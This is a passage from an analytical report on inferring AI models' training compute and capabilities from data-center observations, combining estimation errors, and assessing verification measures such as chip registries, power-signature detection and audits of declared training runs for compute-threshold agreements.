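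Ho and colleagues' results give a rough value for the slope. They found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, with:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Combined with their estimate that capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of compute, this makes the horizon proportional to compute^0.62. Ten times the compute gives a horizon about four times as long, and a factor-of-8 error in effective compute becomes a factor-of-3.6 error in the horizon. If the predicted horizon is 12 hours, the actual one could be anywhere from 3 to 43 hours.

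These estimates of the effect of compute come from Llama and Qwen models released in 2023 and 2024, which had no reasoning training. The relationship between raw training compute and capability has since weakened. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3 with about a fifth more total training compute, and the ECI rose from 133 to 140. At the Llama rate, that gain would have required about seven times the compute. Nobody outside the companies can properly test the relationship for the leading models of 2026, because the companies don't publish training compute.

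### Predicting a ceiling instead of an average

Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating what the best models achieve at each level of pre-training compute. They use the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models at that level exceed. Their fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data. At 10²⁴ FLOP, their estimates are 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test.

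A ceiling is steadier than an average because it depends less on who trained the models. Hundreds of people may adapt the same base model, and many do it badly or care about something the test doesn't measure. Their failures lower the average but not the ceiling, which depends on only a few competent attempts. Zhang and colleagues don't use the single highest score as the ceiling, because that score could be a fluke.

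The method was tested by fitting the ceiling to models from one period and applying it to models from the next few months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics test, later models kept scoring above the ceiling, so the ceiling for a given amount of compute was rising.

The test was easier than it sounds. A ceiling that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve, so some of the stability came from the best scores changing little in a few months. Zhang and colleagues also checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had reached. A model from an unusually large site would be outside that range, and there may be no similar models from which to calculate a percentile.

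A ceiling is still more useful to an inspector than an average, because a treaty is meant to prevent the most dangerous model that someone could build with a given amount of compute. However, the estimate is a ceiling only for the methods used by developers in the data, and a new technique could raise it.

### What happens after training

A finished model can do more computing before it answers, usually by writing out longer reasoning, or it can make several attempts. It also relies on agent software, often called a harness, which passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The table shows how much these choices changed the results of two OpenAI models in 2026.

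| What changed | Model and test | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort, low to maximum | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Reasoning effort, low to maximum | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (OpenAI's features) | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Reasoning effort, medium to maximum | GPT-6 Astra, Intelligence Index | 50 | 53 |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (maximum effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
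| Harness | GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench | 56% | 59% |
| One attempt or up to four | GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| One attempt or up to four | GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an alternative harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness, and the full test cost less to run.

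OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same features also improved the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news outlets nevertheless compared Astra's best score with the features on, 99.9%, with a score of 7.8% that Sol got in the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

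The effect is much smaller on some other tests. The two Terminal-Bench results, which measure work in a computer's command line, come from separate evaluations by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), one of which ran Astra in OpenAI's coding software. Reasoning effort also changed Astra's score on the firm's overall Intelligence Index by only three points, but that was enough to change its ranking against Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* gives Opus 5 a score of 51 at maximum effort, which is above Astra's score at medium effort and below its score at maximum.

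Extra attempts help less than simple probability would imply. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions without its source code. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 96% of tasks within four attempts. OpenAI reports that it solved 68.7%, so it apparently could not solve many of the tasks however often it tried.

Testers who use a poor harness, a low effort setting or a single attempt can badly understate what a model can do. Someone else may later get more from the same model without further training. A forecast that starts from training compute should specify these conditions, because otherwise a later test can't show whether it was right.

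### Specific abilities

Two models with the same overall score can differ a lot on particular tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on its Intelligence Index and at 62 on its index of coding agents, but Astra led 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench. Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index but did worse on DeepSWE, a software engineering test (68% against 72%), and on a test of professional work across 44 occupations.

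In cybersecurity, the gap is in the other direction. Astra's ECI is about five points higher than Sol's. If SRE-Bench scores rose with ECI as steeply as ARC-AGI scores do, five points would raise Sol's 55.9% to about 78%, but Astra scored 88%. A forecast based on general capability would have underestimated Astra's cybersecurity ability, which governments care about a great deal.

Developers cause many of these differences by choosing what to train for, and a FLOP count would not reveal them. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's models have done better at software engineering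 than their general scores imply. Their weakness in mathematics has shrunk to less than a point in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Measurement is also harder for a narrow ability, because fewer tests cover it. If nine tests have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their average is typically a third as large, but an index for one field may use as few as two tests. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes adding 34 to build an index for that field. These specialized indices can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another over the long run, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index. A model built for a single purpose can be very capable at it and still get a low general score.

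### Is general capability predictable?

There is good evidence for part of the common reply that these irregularities average out, so general capability is predictable even if single skills aren't. Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.68 even between tests from different fields. Some of that agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since almost any test ranks a 2025 model above one from 2019. Tests may agree less about models released within a few months of each other.

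The trend in the ECI has been even more regular. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, scored 166. The line gives 165.3 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171.

But that trend measures change over time, not with training compute. The record rose by only about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived. Extending that earlier trend from September 2024 would have given a forecast of about 145 two years later, which is 21 points too low. The ECI rose by 12 points between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, although OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5.

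If an observer already knows that a site's tenant is about to set a new record, the release date may predict the model's general capability better than the building does. The interval around the trend in record models' capability over time extends roughly 3 points below the line and 6 above, while uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency alone can move an estimate based on the building by about 7 points either way. The date helps much less if the tenant could equally be training a small, cheap model, because a photograph of the site wouldn't show which kind of model it was.

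## Combining the errors of every step

Each step in inferring a model's abilities from a data center's cooling equipment has its own error range. The combined uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty in the power estimate alone, but smaller than multiplying the worst cases from every step would suggest.

### Why variances add

Training compute is a product of five quantities, and logarithms turn a product into a sum:

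log(training compute) = log(IT power) + log(peak FLOP/s per watt) + log(utilization) + log(share of site) + log(duration)

On this scale, an error in any one quantity shifts the total by an amount equal to that error. The conversion is exact for products, according to the standard guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008). The more familiar method of combining percentage errors is an approximation, and a poor one when an estimate could be off by a factor of four.

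Suppose two of the terms have errors a and b. The square of their combined error is:

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

If the errors are unrelated, they have opposite signs about as often as they have the same sign, so over many cases the 2ab term averages out to zero. The average squared error is called the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation. For independent errors, then:

total standard deviation = √(sum of the squared standard deviations)

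If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations, so 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5, not 0.7. Squaring gives the largest error the most weight, so combining 0.1 with 0.4 gives only 0.41.

People often multiply all the high ends together and all the low ends together instead. The resulting range is far too wide, because its ends correspond to every estimate being badly wrong in the same direction. A forum post, *expected value and uncertainty without full monte carlo*, gives the example of three independent quantities, each with a 100-fold gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles. Multiplying the extremes gives a million-fold gap for the product, but the true gap between the product's 5th and 95th percentiles is about 2,900-fold.

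Risk analysts have known about this mistake for decades. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, showed that multiplying the 95th percentiles of several inputs gives a result well beyond the 95th percentile of the product. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticizes the US Environmental Protection Agency for a similar mistake at contaminated sites. The agency wanted no more than 5 to 10% of exposed people to face a risk above its target, but its guidance combined so many cautious assumptions that cleanups had to be much stricter than this goal required.

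### The calculation for the hypothetical site

The table lists the central estimates and error ranges for the 239 MW site. All are illustrative, since setting each range took some judgment. They also assume that the observer knows roughly which chips the owner was buying and that a final training run took place at the site.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Standard deviation (log₁₀) | Factor, 90% of the time | Share of total variance |
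|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 239 MW | 0.11 | 1.5 | 2% |
| Peak speed per watt | 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 0.11 | 1.5 | 2% |
| Utilization | 23% | 0.14 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Share of the site | 21% | 0.38 | 4.2 | 28% |
| Duration | 3 months | 0.18 | 2 | 6% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Typical leading developer | 0.55 | 8 | 58% |

The first five rows multiply out to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Their errors combine to:

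√(0.11² + 0.11² + 0.14² + 0.38² + 0.18²) = 0.47

10^(1.645 × 0.47) = 5.9

The estimate of training compute is therefore within a factor of about 6 of the true value 90% of the time, which gives a range of 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the run passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is over 99%. The chance is about 75% that it passed 10²⁶ and about 7% that it passed 10²⁷.

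Adding algorithmic efficiency gives the error in effective compute:

√(0.47² + 0.55²) = 0.72

The 90% range for effective compute, measured by the methods of a typical leading developer, is 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an uncertainty of about a factor of 15 in either direction, compared with a factor of 1.5 for the observer's initial estimate of power.

The 0.55 for efficiency excludes the part of the spread that probably comes from errors in Mertens and colleagues' compute figures. The calculation already has a separate allowance for errors in compute, and JCGM warns against counting the same uncertainty twice. With the uncorrected 0.63, the total would be a factor of about 20, and efficiency would account for 64% of the variance, the share of the site for 23% and power for 2%.

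Multiplying the six worst cases gives a factor of about 260, or 355 with the uncorrected figure. If the errors are independent, the true value would exceed 260 times the estimate in about one case in 2,400.

Power accounts for so little of the variance that measuring it perfectly would reduce the total factor only from 15.5 to 15.0. Not knowing the chip type would raise the factor to about 16. It would also lower the central estimate, because the observer would have to allow for slower chips.

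### What the range means for capability

On the exam MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A factor of 15 in effective compute therefore moves the log-odds by 0.94. If the central forecast is a score of 50%, the 90% range is 28 to 72%. With the uncorrected efficiency spread, the range is 26 to 74%.

The data behind this relationship end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so the relationship is more useful for illustrating the size of the error than for predicting a current model's score.

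The gain in log-odds from compute also varies with model size. Among models from major developers, log-odds rose by only 0.47 with each tenfold increase in compute for the larger half, compared with 1.10 for the smaller half. Using the lower figure would shrink the part of the forecast's error that comes from physical compute by two fifths. The part that comes from efficiency would stay the same if large models' scores vary as much as other models' scores do, because Mertens and colleagues observed efficiency as differences in scores and then converted those differences into compute. The forecast's range would then be 31 to 69%.

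Within one family of models, ten times the compute added about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, the same uncertainty is 9 or 10 points either way, or about eight months of progress at the recent pace. The length of task a model can complete half the time would be uncertain by a factor of 5.5, so a forecast of 12 hours would mean a range of 2 to 66 hours. Neither range includes the error in the conversion.

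### How much depends on algorithmic efficiency

The total depends more on the figure for efficiency than on any other input. The table recalculates it under different assumptions.

| Assumption about efficiency | Standard deviation | Total factor, 90% | Variance from efficiency | Variance from share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0 | 6 | 0% | 65% |
| Leading developers within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | 8 | 28% | 47% |
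| Corrected spread | 0.55 | 15 | 58% | 28% |
| Uncorrected spread | 0.63 | 20 | 64% | 23% |
| Spread on difficult mathematics | 0.89 | 45 | 78% | 14% |

If leading developers' efficiency is within a factor of 3 of the typical value 90% of the time, the run's share of the site becomes the largest source of error. The two errors are equal when the factor is 4.2.

Some evidence supports the factor of 3. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues on the larger models, xAI ranks as the most efficient of the four leading American developers and Google as the least, with OpenAI and Anthropic in between. When the published coefficients are converted into compute, the gap between xAI and Google is about 6.6-fold, or a factor of 2.6 on either side of the midpoint.

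But these are lasting differences between companies, with large margins of error. The regression leaves 39% of the variation in scores unexplained, including differences between models from the same company. A factor of 3 would be right only if a company's most important models were much more consistent than its models in general. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a strong counterexample, since their capability scores imply an efficiency gap of more than 28-fold within six months at one company. The factor of 3 looks optimistic unless the observer already knows a lot about the developer's current methods.

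### Published simulations

Researchers often do calculations like this one by Monte Carlo simulation, with thousands of random draws. For simple products of independent quantities, a simulation gives nearly the same answer as the rule above.

Denain and Wu's study of Chinese developers' spending provides a check. Their main uncertain inputs were utilization and the price of a chip-hour, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12 in log10 units. These combine to 0.18, or a factor of 2.0 either way for a 90% range. For MiniMax without its video models, their simulation gave a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5% for the share of spending that went into final runs, which is a factor of 1.9 either way.

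Simulations are more useful when the calculation isn't a simple product. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used the total compute available for AI to estimate how many models would exceed various thresholds. They first estimated how much of the total would go to training released models, then divided that amount among models of different sizes. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew a new value for the share of all training compute used by the year's largest model, mostly between 5% and 50%. Low values changed the results substantially, so the estimates depend heavily on how developers divide their compute, as they did at the hypothetical site.

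Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. When they applied their method to 2020 through 2023, all 24 observed counts fell within the 90% ranges, whereas accurate 90% ranges would miss two or three. But they had fitted the method to data from the same years, and some of the counts were easy to get right, such as zero models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020.

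In 2023, Epoch AI published a more ambitious simulation that multiplied spending, computing per dollar and algorithmic progress to forecast effective compute, then compared the result with the amount that AI might need to transform the economy. Two of the inputs for that requirement came from a poll of Epoch AI's researchers. The ranges for these inputs imply standard deviations of about 0.7 and 0.8, larger than any in the calculation for the hypothetical site. Running the simulation many times doesn't make such inputs more reliable. Epoch AI also had to fix a bug that made the requirement far too low in a small percentage of runs, which is a good reason to check a simulation against a hand calculation.

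### Errors that move together

Two errors are correlated if knowing one helps predict the other. The correlation r is 1 if they always move together in proportion, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. The variance of their sum is then:

variance = (first standard deviation)² + (second)² + 2r × first × second

JCGM illustrates the effect with ten electrical resistors calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Connecting the ten in series gives a total uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten equally. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohms.

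The same thing can happen when an analyst adds up data centers. A standard deviation of 0.11 means that a site's power is typically off by almost 30%. If the errors at ten equally large sites were independent, the error in their total would be about 9%. But Epoch AI uses one cooling model for many sites and assumes the same 14% overhead for networking and other equipment wherever it calculates power from chips. If either is biased, adding more sites won't cancel that error.

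Denain and Wu allowed for such shared errors by applying the same utilization and price to every model. If they had drawn separate values for each of nine equally expensive models, much of the error would have canceled, and the 90% factor for the total cost would have dropped from 2.0 to about 1.3.

At the hypothetical site, some correlations between errors would narrow the range and others would widen it. Errors in the share of the site and in the duration tend to partly cancel, and a correlation of −0.5 between them lowers the factor for training compute from 6 to 4.4. But a company with excellent engineers may have both high utilization and high algorithmic efficiency, and a correlation of 0.5 between these raises the factor for effective compute from 15 to 19.

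Multiplying the worst cases is correct only if all the errors are perfectly correlated. There is no obvious reason why an error in judging a cooling tower would be correlated with an error in judging a training recipe.

### Large mistakes and shared bias

A bell curve can badly understate the chance of a large error. Epoch AI noticed that its first result for Microsoft's site in Wisconsin was about four times too high. With a standard deviation of 0.11, an error that large should occur about once in ten million estimates, but Epoch AI has analyzed only about a hundred sites.

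In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation to estimate the carbon emissions from training thousands of open models. They multiplied training compute by the energy used per operation, the data center's overhead and the carbon intensity of the local electricity. For the models with the least information, they combined the percentage errors and got an uncertainty of 90 to 150%. Taken literally, an uncertainty above 100% would allow for negative emissions, but they interpret the range as a factor of 2 to 3.

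Wang and colleagues then compared their estimates with the emissions reported for 292 models. About 74% were within a factor of 2. If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 93% should have been within a factor of 3, but only 82% were. Errors larger than a factor of 3 were therefore more than twice as common as the bell curve predicts, even though the researchers say they had removed unreliable disclosures and trimmed outliers.

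The study also shows how internal checks can make a method look too accurate. When known information was hidden and re-estimated, 90% of the results for the least-documented type of model changed by less than a factor of about 2. The results matched reported emissions less closely, although some of those reports may also be wrong.

For the hypothetical site, a rare mistake about power would make little difference to the overall range. A 5% chance of an undetected fourfold error would raise the standard deviation for power from 0.11 to about 0.17, but the total factor for effective compute only from 15 to 16. Unexpectedly large errors in efficiency or in the share of the site would matter much more, but there is too little data to say how common they are.

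The rule does not account for bias, because it assumes that errors scatter around a correct central value. Past estimates of training compute, for instance, have more often been too high than too low. If the central estimate for the hypothetical site were typically twice the true value, the stated 90% range would contain the true value 83% of the time. About 16% of true values would fall below the range and 1% above it.

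JCGM advises correcting a known bias instead of widening the range to cover it. For example, an analyst who applies a typical 16-bit utilization of 40% to 8-bit peak speeds should lower it to about 23%. Keeping the 40% and stating a larger margin would leave the estimate too high. Unknown bias is harder to deal with. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their central forecasts are too low because their database leaves out many less notable models, and that their 90% ranges don't account for this.

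An error range expressed as a multiplicative factor can't include zero, so it leaves out the possibility that the site isn't training a final model at all, as was probably the case at Colossus 1 after Anthropic rented it. An observer has to estimate that probability separately. If it is 40%, the probability of a run above 10²⁶ FLOP at the hypothetical site falls from 75% to 45%.

### Hard limits and ceilings

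Cutting off the bell curve for the run's share of the site at 100% lowers the central estimate of training compute by about 7% and the 90% factor from 5.9 to 5.4.

The exact shape of the curve matters even less. An observer might know only that the share is between 5 and 100%, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. JCGM gives the standard deviation of a flat distribution as half its width divided by √3, which is 0.38 here, the same as in the original calculation.

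The 2023 simulation by Epoch AI handles limits with a formula that bends values smoothly toward a maximum:

limited value = limit × (1 − e^(−value ÷ limit))

This works for trends such as spending, which should slow as they approach a limit. It would be a bad choice for the share of a site used for one run, because a developer can use 90%, and this method would turn that into 59%.

Hard limits also let an observer calculate a ceiling, the most compute a run could have used. Suppose the chips at the hypothetical site came online six months ago. The ceiling assumes that one run has used all of them ever since, at the high end of the range for utilization:

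5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 100% × 6 months = 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The ceiling is 14 times the best guess, but it requires much less guesswork. The observer no longer has to estimate the share of the site or the duration, and the assumed utilization of 35% is well above the highest published figure for 8-bit training, about 25%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in power and chips, which together are known to within a factor of 1.8. With that uncertainty included, the ceiling is about 5.5 × 10²⁷ with 95% confidence.

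The top of the earlier 90% range, 1.2 × 10²⁷, is an upper limit with the same nominal confidence as the ceiling, but it is lower. It would be wrong if the tenant gave one run more of the site, or more time, than developers usually do. The ceiling would still hold, as long as the run didn't use chips at other sites.

Ceilings are good for rejecting exaggerated claims, such as a run of 10²⁸ FLOP at the hypothetical site, which would be almost impossible. They are much less useful for showing that a large site stayed under a low limit, since this site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. The six-month ceiling stays below 10²⁶ FLOP only if a site has fewer than about 9,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 13 MW if it holds H100s.

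Chip production data can also put a ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They think much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving about a million as a rough upper bound. This bound is loose because they think even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide.

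It is also sensitive to small errors, because subtracting one large number from another magnifies them. If the production total were 10% too low, the actual number of untraced chips would be 6.5 million instead of 4.5 million, almost half again as many.

Each of these ceilings limits compute more firmly than it limits capability. A run can't use more chips than exist, but nobody knows how efficient algorithms can become.

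### Comparing one developer over time

An observer may care more about how much a developer's effective compute has grown than about the exact compute behind a model. Growth is a ratio of two estimates, so any error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out.

The buildings at Stargate Abilene, for example, share a design, so going from two buildings to six triples the site's power. An observer who overestimated the power of each building by 30% would still get the growth right.

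If both estimates have the same standard deviation and their errors have a correlation of r, then:

standard deviation of the ratio = standard deviation of one estimate × √(2 × (1 − r))

The table applies this to the hypothetical site's effective compute, with a factor of 15 for each estimate on its own.

| Correlation between the two errors | Factor for the ratio, 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
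| 0.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 |

A comparison of two unrelated developers is close to the first row, so the ratio is far less certain than either estimate. A comparison is more accurate than a single estimate only when the correlation is above 0.5. A correlation that high is plausible for two runs by one developer at the same site a few months apart, especially if both runs used the same chips and similar training methods.

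A high correlation requires the developer's habits to stay the same. If the developer uses a fifth of the site for the first run and four fifths for the second, an observer who assumes equal shares will underestimate the growth by a factor of four. A change in methods can cause even larger errors, as the switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would have in any forecast based on the growth of OpenAI's computing capacity.

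## Which further observations would narrow the estimate

An extra observation helps only if it removes one of the large errors. The table repeats the calculation for the hypothetical site, setting to zero the error in whatever the observer has learned. Each number is a factor, and the true value lies within that factor of the estimate 90% of the time. The last column uses the wider, uncorrected spread in algorithmic efficiency.

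| What the observer learns | Training compute | Effective compute | Effective compute, uncorrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.9 | 15.5 | 19.6 |
| IT power | 5.6 | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| IT power and peak speed | 5.4 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
| The run's share of the site | 2.8 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| The run's share and duration | 2.2 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Training compute | 1 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| The developer's efficiency six months ago | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

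Knowing the power supply exactly would barely narrow the estimate. Even an exact FLOP count would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of 8 to 11, which only evidence about the model or its training recipe can remove. Knowing how efficient the developer was six months ago helps about as much as knowing the FLOP count. Knowing both would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 2.8, provided the developer still uses the same kind of recipe.

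### Counting the chips

A chip registry lists who owns which AI chips and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which operators report their chips to a central regulator, and inspectors visit to check a random sample.

At the hypothetical site, a registry would replace both the cooling estimate and the guess about the chips. The factor for effective compute would fall only from 15.5 to 14.5, because a registry doesn't show what the chips are doing. The ceiling on a six-month run, at 95% confidence, would fall proportionally more, from 5.5 × 10²⁷ to 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

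A complete chip registry would also cover the many sites missing from public databases, so it could put an upper limit on the size of a training run split between several of them. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. New chips are easier to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

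### Finding out what the chips are doing

Billing records may be the simplest evidence of who uses a site. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record which types of chip each customer uses and for how many hours. At a shared site, these records would show each tenant's share of the use. They would help less when one tenant rents the whole site, and they may not exist if a developer owns its chips.

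Power meters can help show whether a site is running any training at all. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results, about once a second. The timing of this cycle drifts when a slow or overheated chip delays the others. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracks these changes. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms for 1% of inference workloads. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

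Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the hypothetical site is mainly training a model and a 40% chance that it is mainly serving users. With those error rates, one alarm raises the chance of training from 60% to 99%, and five minutes without an alarm lowers it to 6%. Continuous readings could also show when the run started and ended. But the main run in the simulation accounted for 90% of the chips' peak power, so the test gives little evidence about whether the alarm would detect a run that uses a fifth of a site.

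Sensors on individual chips could measure the share directly. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters.

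If this works equally well on other chips, an inspector could check a random sample. With 100 chips and a true share of 21%, the standard error is:

√(0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 100) = 0.041

The inspector's figure would then fall between about 14 and 28% in 90% of cases, which would cut the factor for training compute from 5.9 to about 3. The figure could still be too high, because the sensors can't detect whether two chips are working on the same run.

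Scher and Thiergart suggest making power measurements more reliable by giving inspectors brief access to the code, so that they can record the power pattern of approved work and compare later readings with it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the current that a chip draws.

They also propose restricting the network, so that groups of perhaps 128 chips have fast connections within the group but slow ones to the outside. That leaves enough capacity to answer users in text, but too little for ordinary training across groups. For one group of GB200 chips at 35% utilization, the ceiling is:

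128 × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 6 months = 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is almost a thousand times lower than the ceiling for the whole site and about a third of the European threshold. But better methods of training over slow connections could make the restriction useless, and reinforcement learning already needs less bandwidth than pre-training.

### Auditing declared training runs

A developer could also declare its training runs and let auditors check them. The counting method would then give the training compute from the declared parameters and training tokens. Auditors would rerun short segments of the training from saved copies of the model and see whether the results match. They would need the data, code and settings, so an audit could also provide evidence about the recipe.

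Auditors don't have to check everything. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the chance that random checks will find at least one false record:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the fraction of records that are false and k is the number checked. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 will find at least one false record 96% of the time, however many records there are in total.

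It is harder to show that no large run is missing from the declarations. Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which compares the declared work with the chip-hours available:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

At 23% utilization, the hypothetical site performs about 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. If auditors can account for 95% of that, the remaining 5% is enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the European threshold. They would have to account for about 99% to rule out a run at the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

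Uncertainty about utilization makes such precision difficult. If the auditors assume 35% and an honest developer achieves 23%, the declared work accounts for only two thirds of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips will be imprecise, and think they are best used where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

### Testing the model

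Testing the finished model removes the need to estimate algorithmic efficiency. A recent leading model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is uncertain by about 3 points either way, compared with 9 or 10 for a forecast based on a data center.

Anyone can test a public model, but testing an unreleased one requires the developer's cooperation. The testers also need proof that they are testing the right model. Some AI chips have a security feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let the test run without showing the model to the testers or the questions to the developer. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

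Employees may know what share of the computing power the training run used, how long it lasted and what recipe it followed. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Interviews and whistleblower programs could therefore reduce several of the largest errors at once.

### How ready the measures are

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of measures in 2024. A "high" rating means they knew of no major technical obstacle. A "medium" rating means the measure requires some invention, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. Their time estimates include both designing and introducing a measure.

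| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power patterns with approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Keeping detailed training records | High | Under 1 year |
| Rerunning parts of declared runs | Medium | 1–5 years |
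| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Proving that the tested model is the right one | Medium | 1–4 years |

These ratings assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. The researchers call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

Baker and colleagues were more cautious about technology in 2025. They considered whistleblower programs and interviews the closest to ready, but were unsure how well they would work. They thought security features inside chips had severe unsolved weaknesses, and that external sensors and network monitors needed more research. They saw using power measurements to distinguish training from inference as a supplement to other methods, because power use reveals too little about the work being done.

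Since then, progress has mostly been in prototypes and designs. In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Six months later Kimpson and colleagues tested their method at a stated false-alarm rate, but only in simulation. For audits, *OVIG* (2026) sets out a procedure for replaying random parts of a training run. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that produces signed training records, so far for small tasks with tables and images. Some researchers hope to replace reruns with mathematical proofs that a run took place as declared, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes these proofs as much harder to produce for training than for inference. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would fingerprint all data entering and leaving a site, so that auditors could later check the operator's records against the fingerprints.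 They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Current rules depend on figures that developers report. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check them.

### The margin a compute threshold needs

To be 95% confident that a run stayed under a limit, an observer needs an estimate below the limit by the same factor that describes the 90% range, since only underestimates matter. The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

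| What the observer knows exactly | Highest estimate for 95% confidence | Highest estimate for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²³ |
| Power and peak speed | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ |
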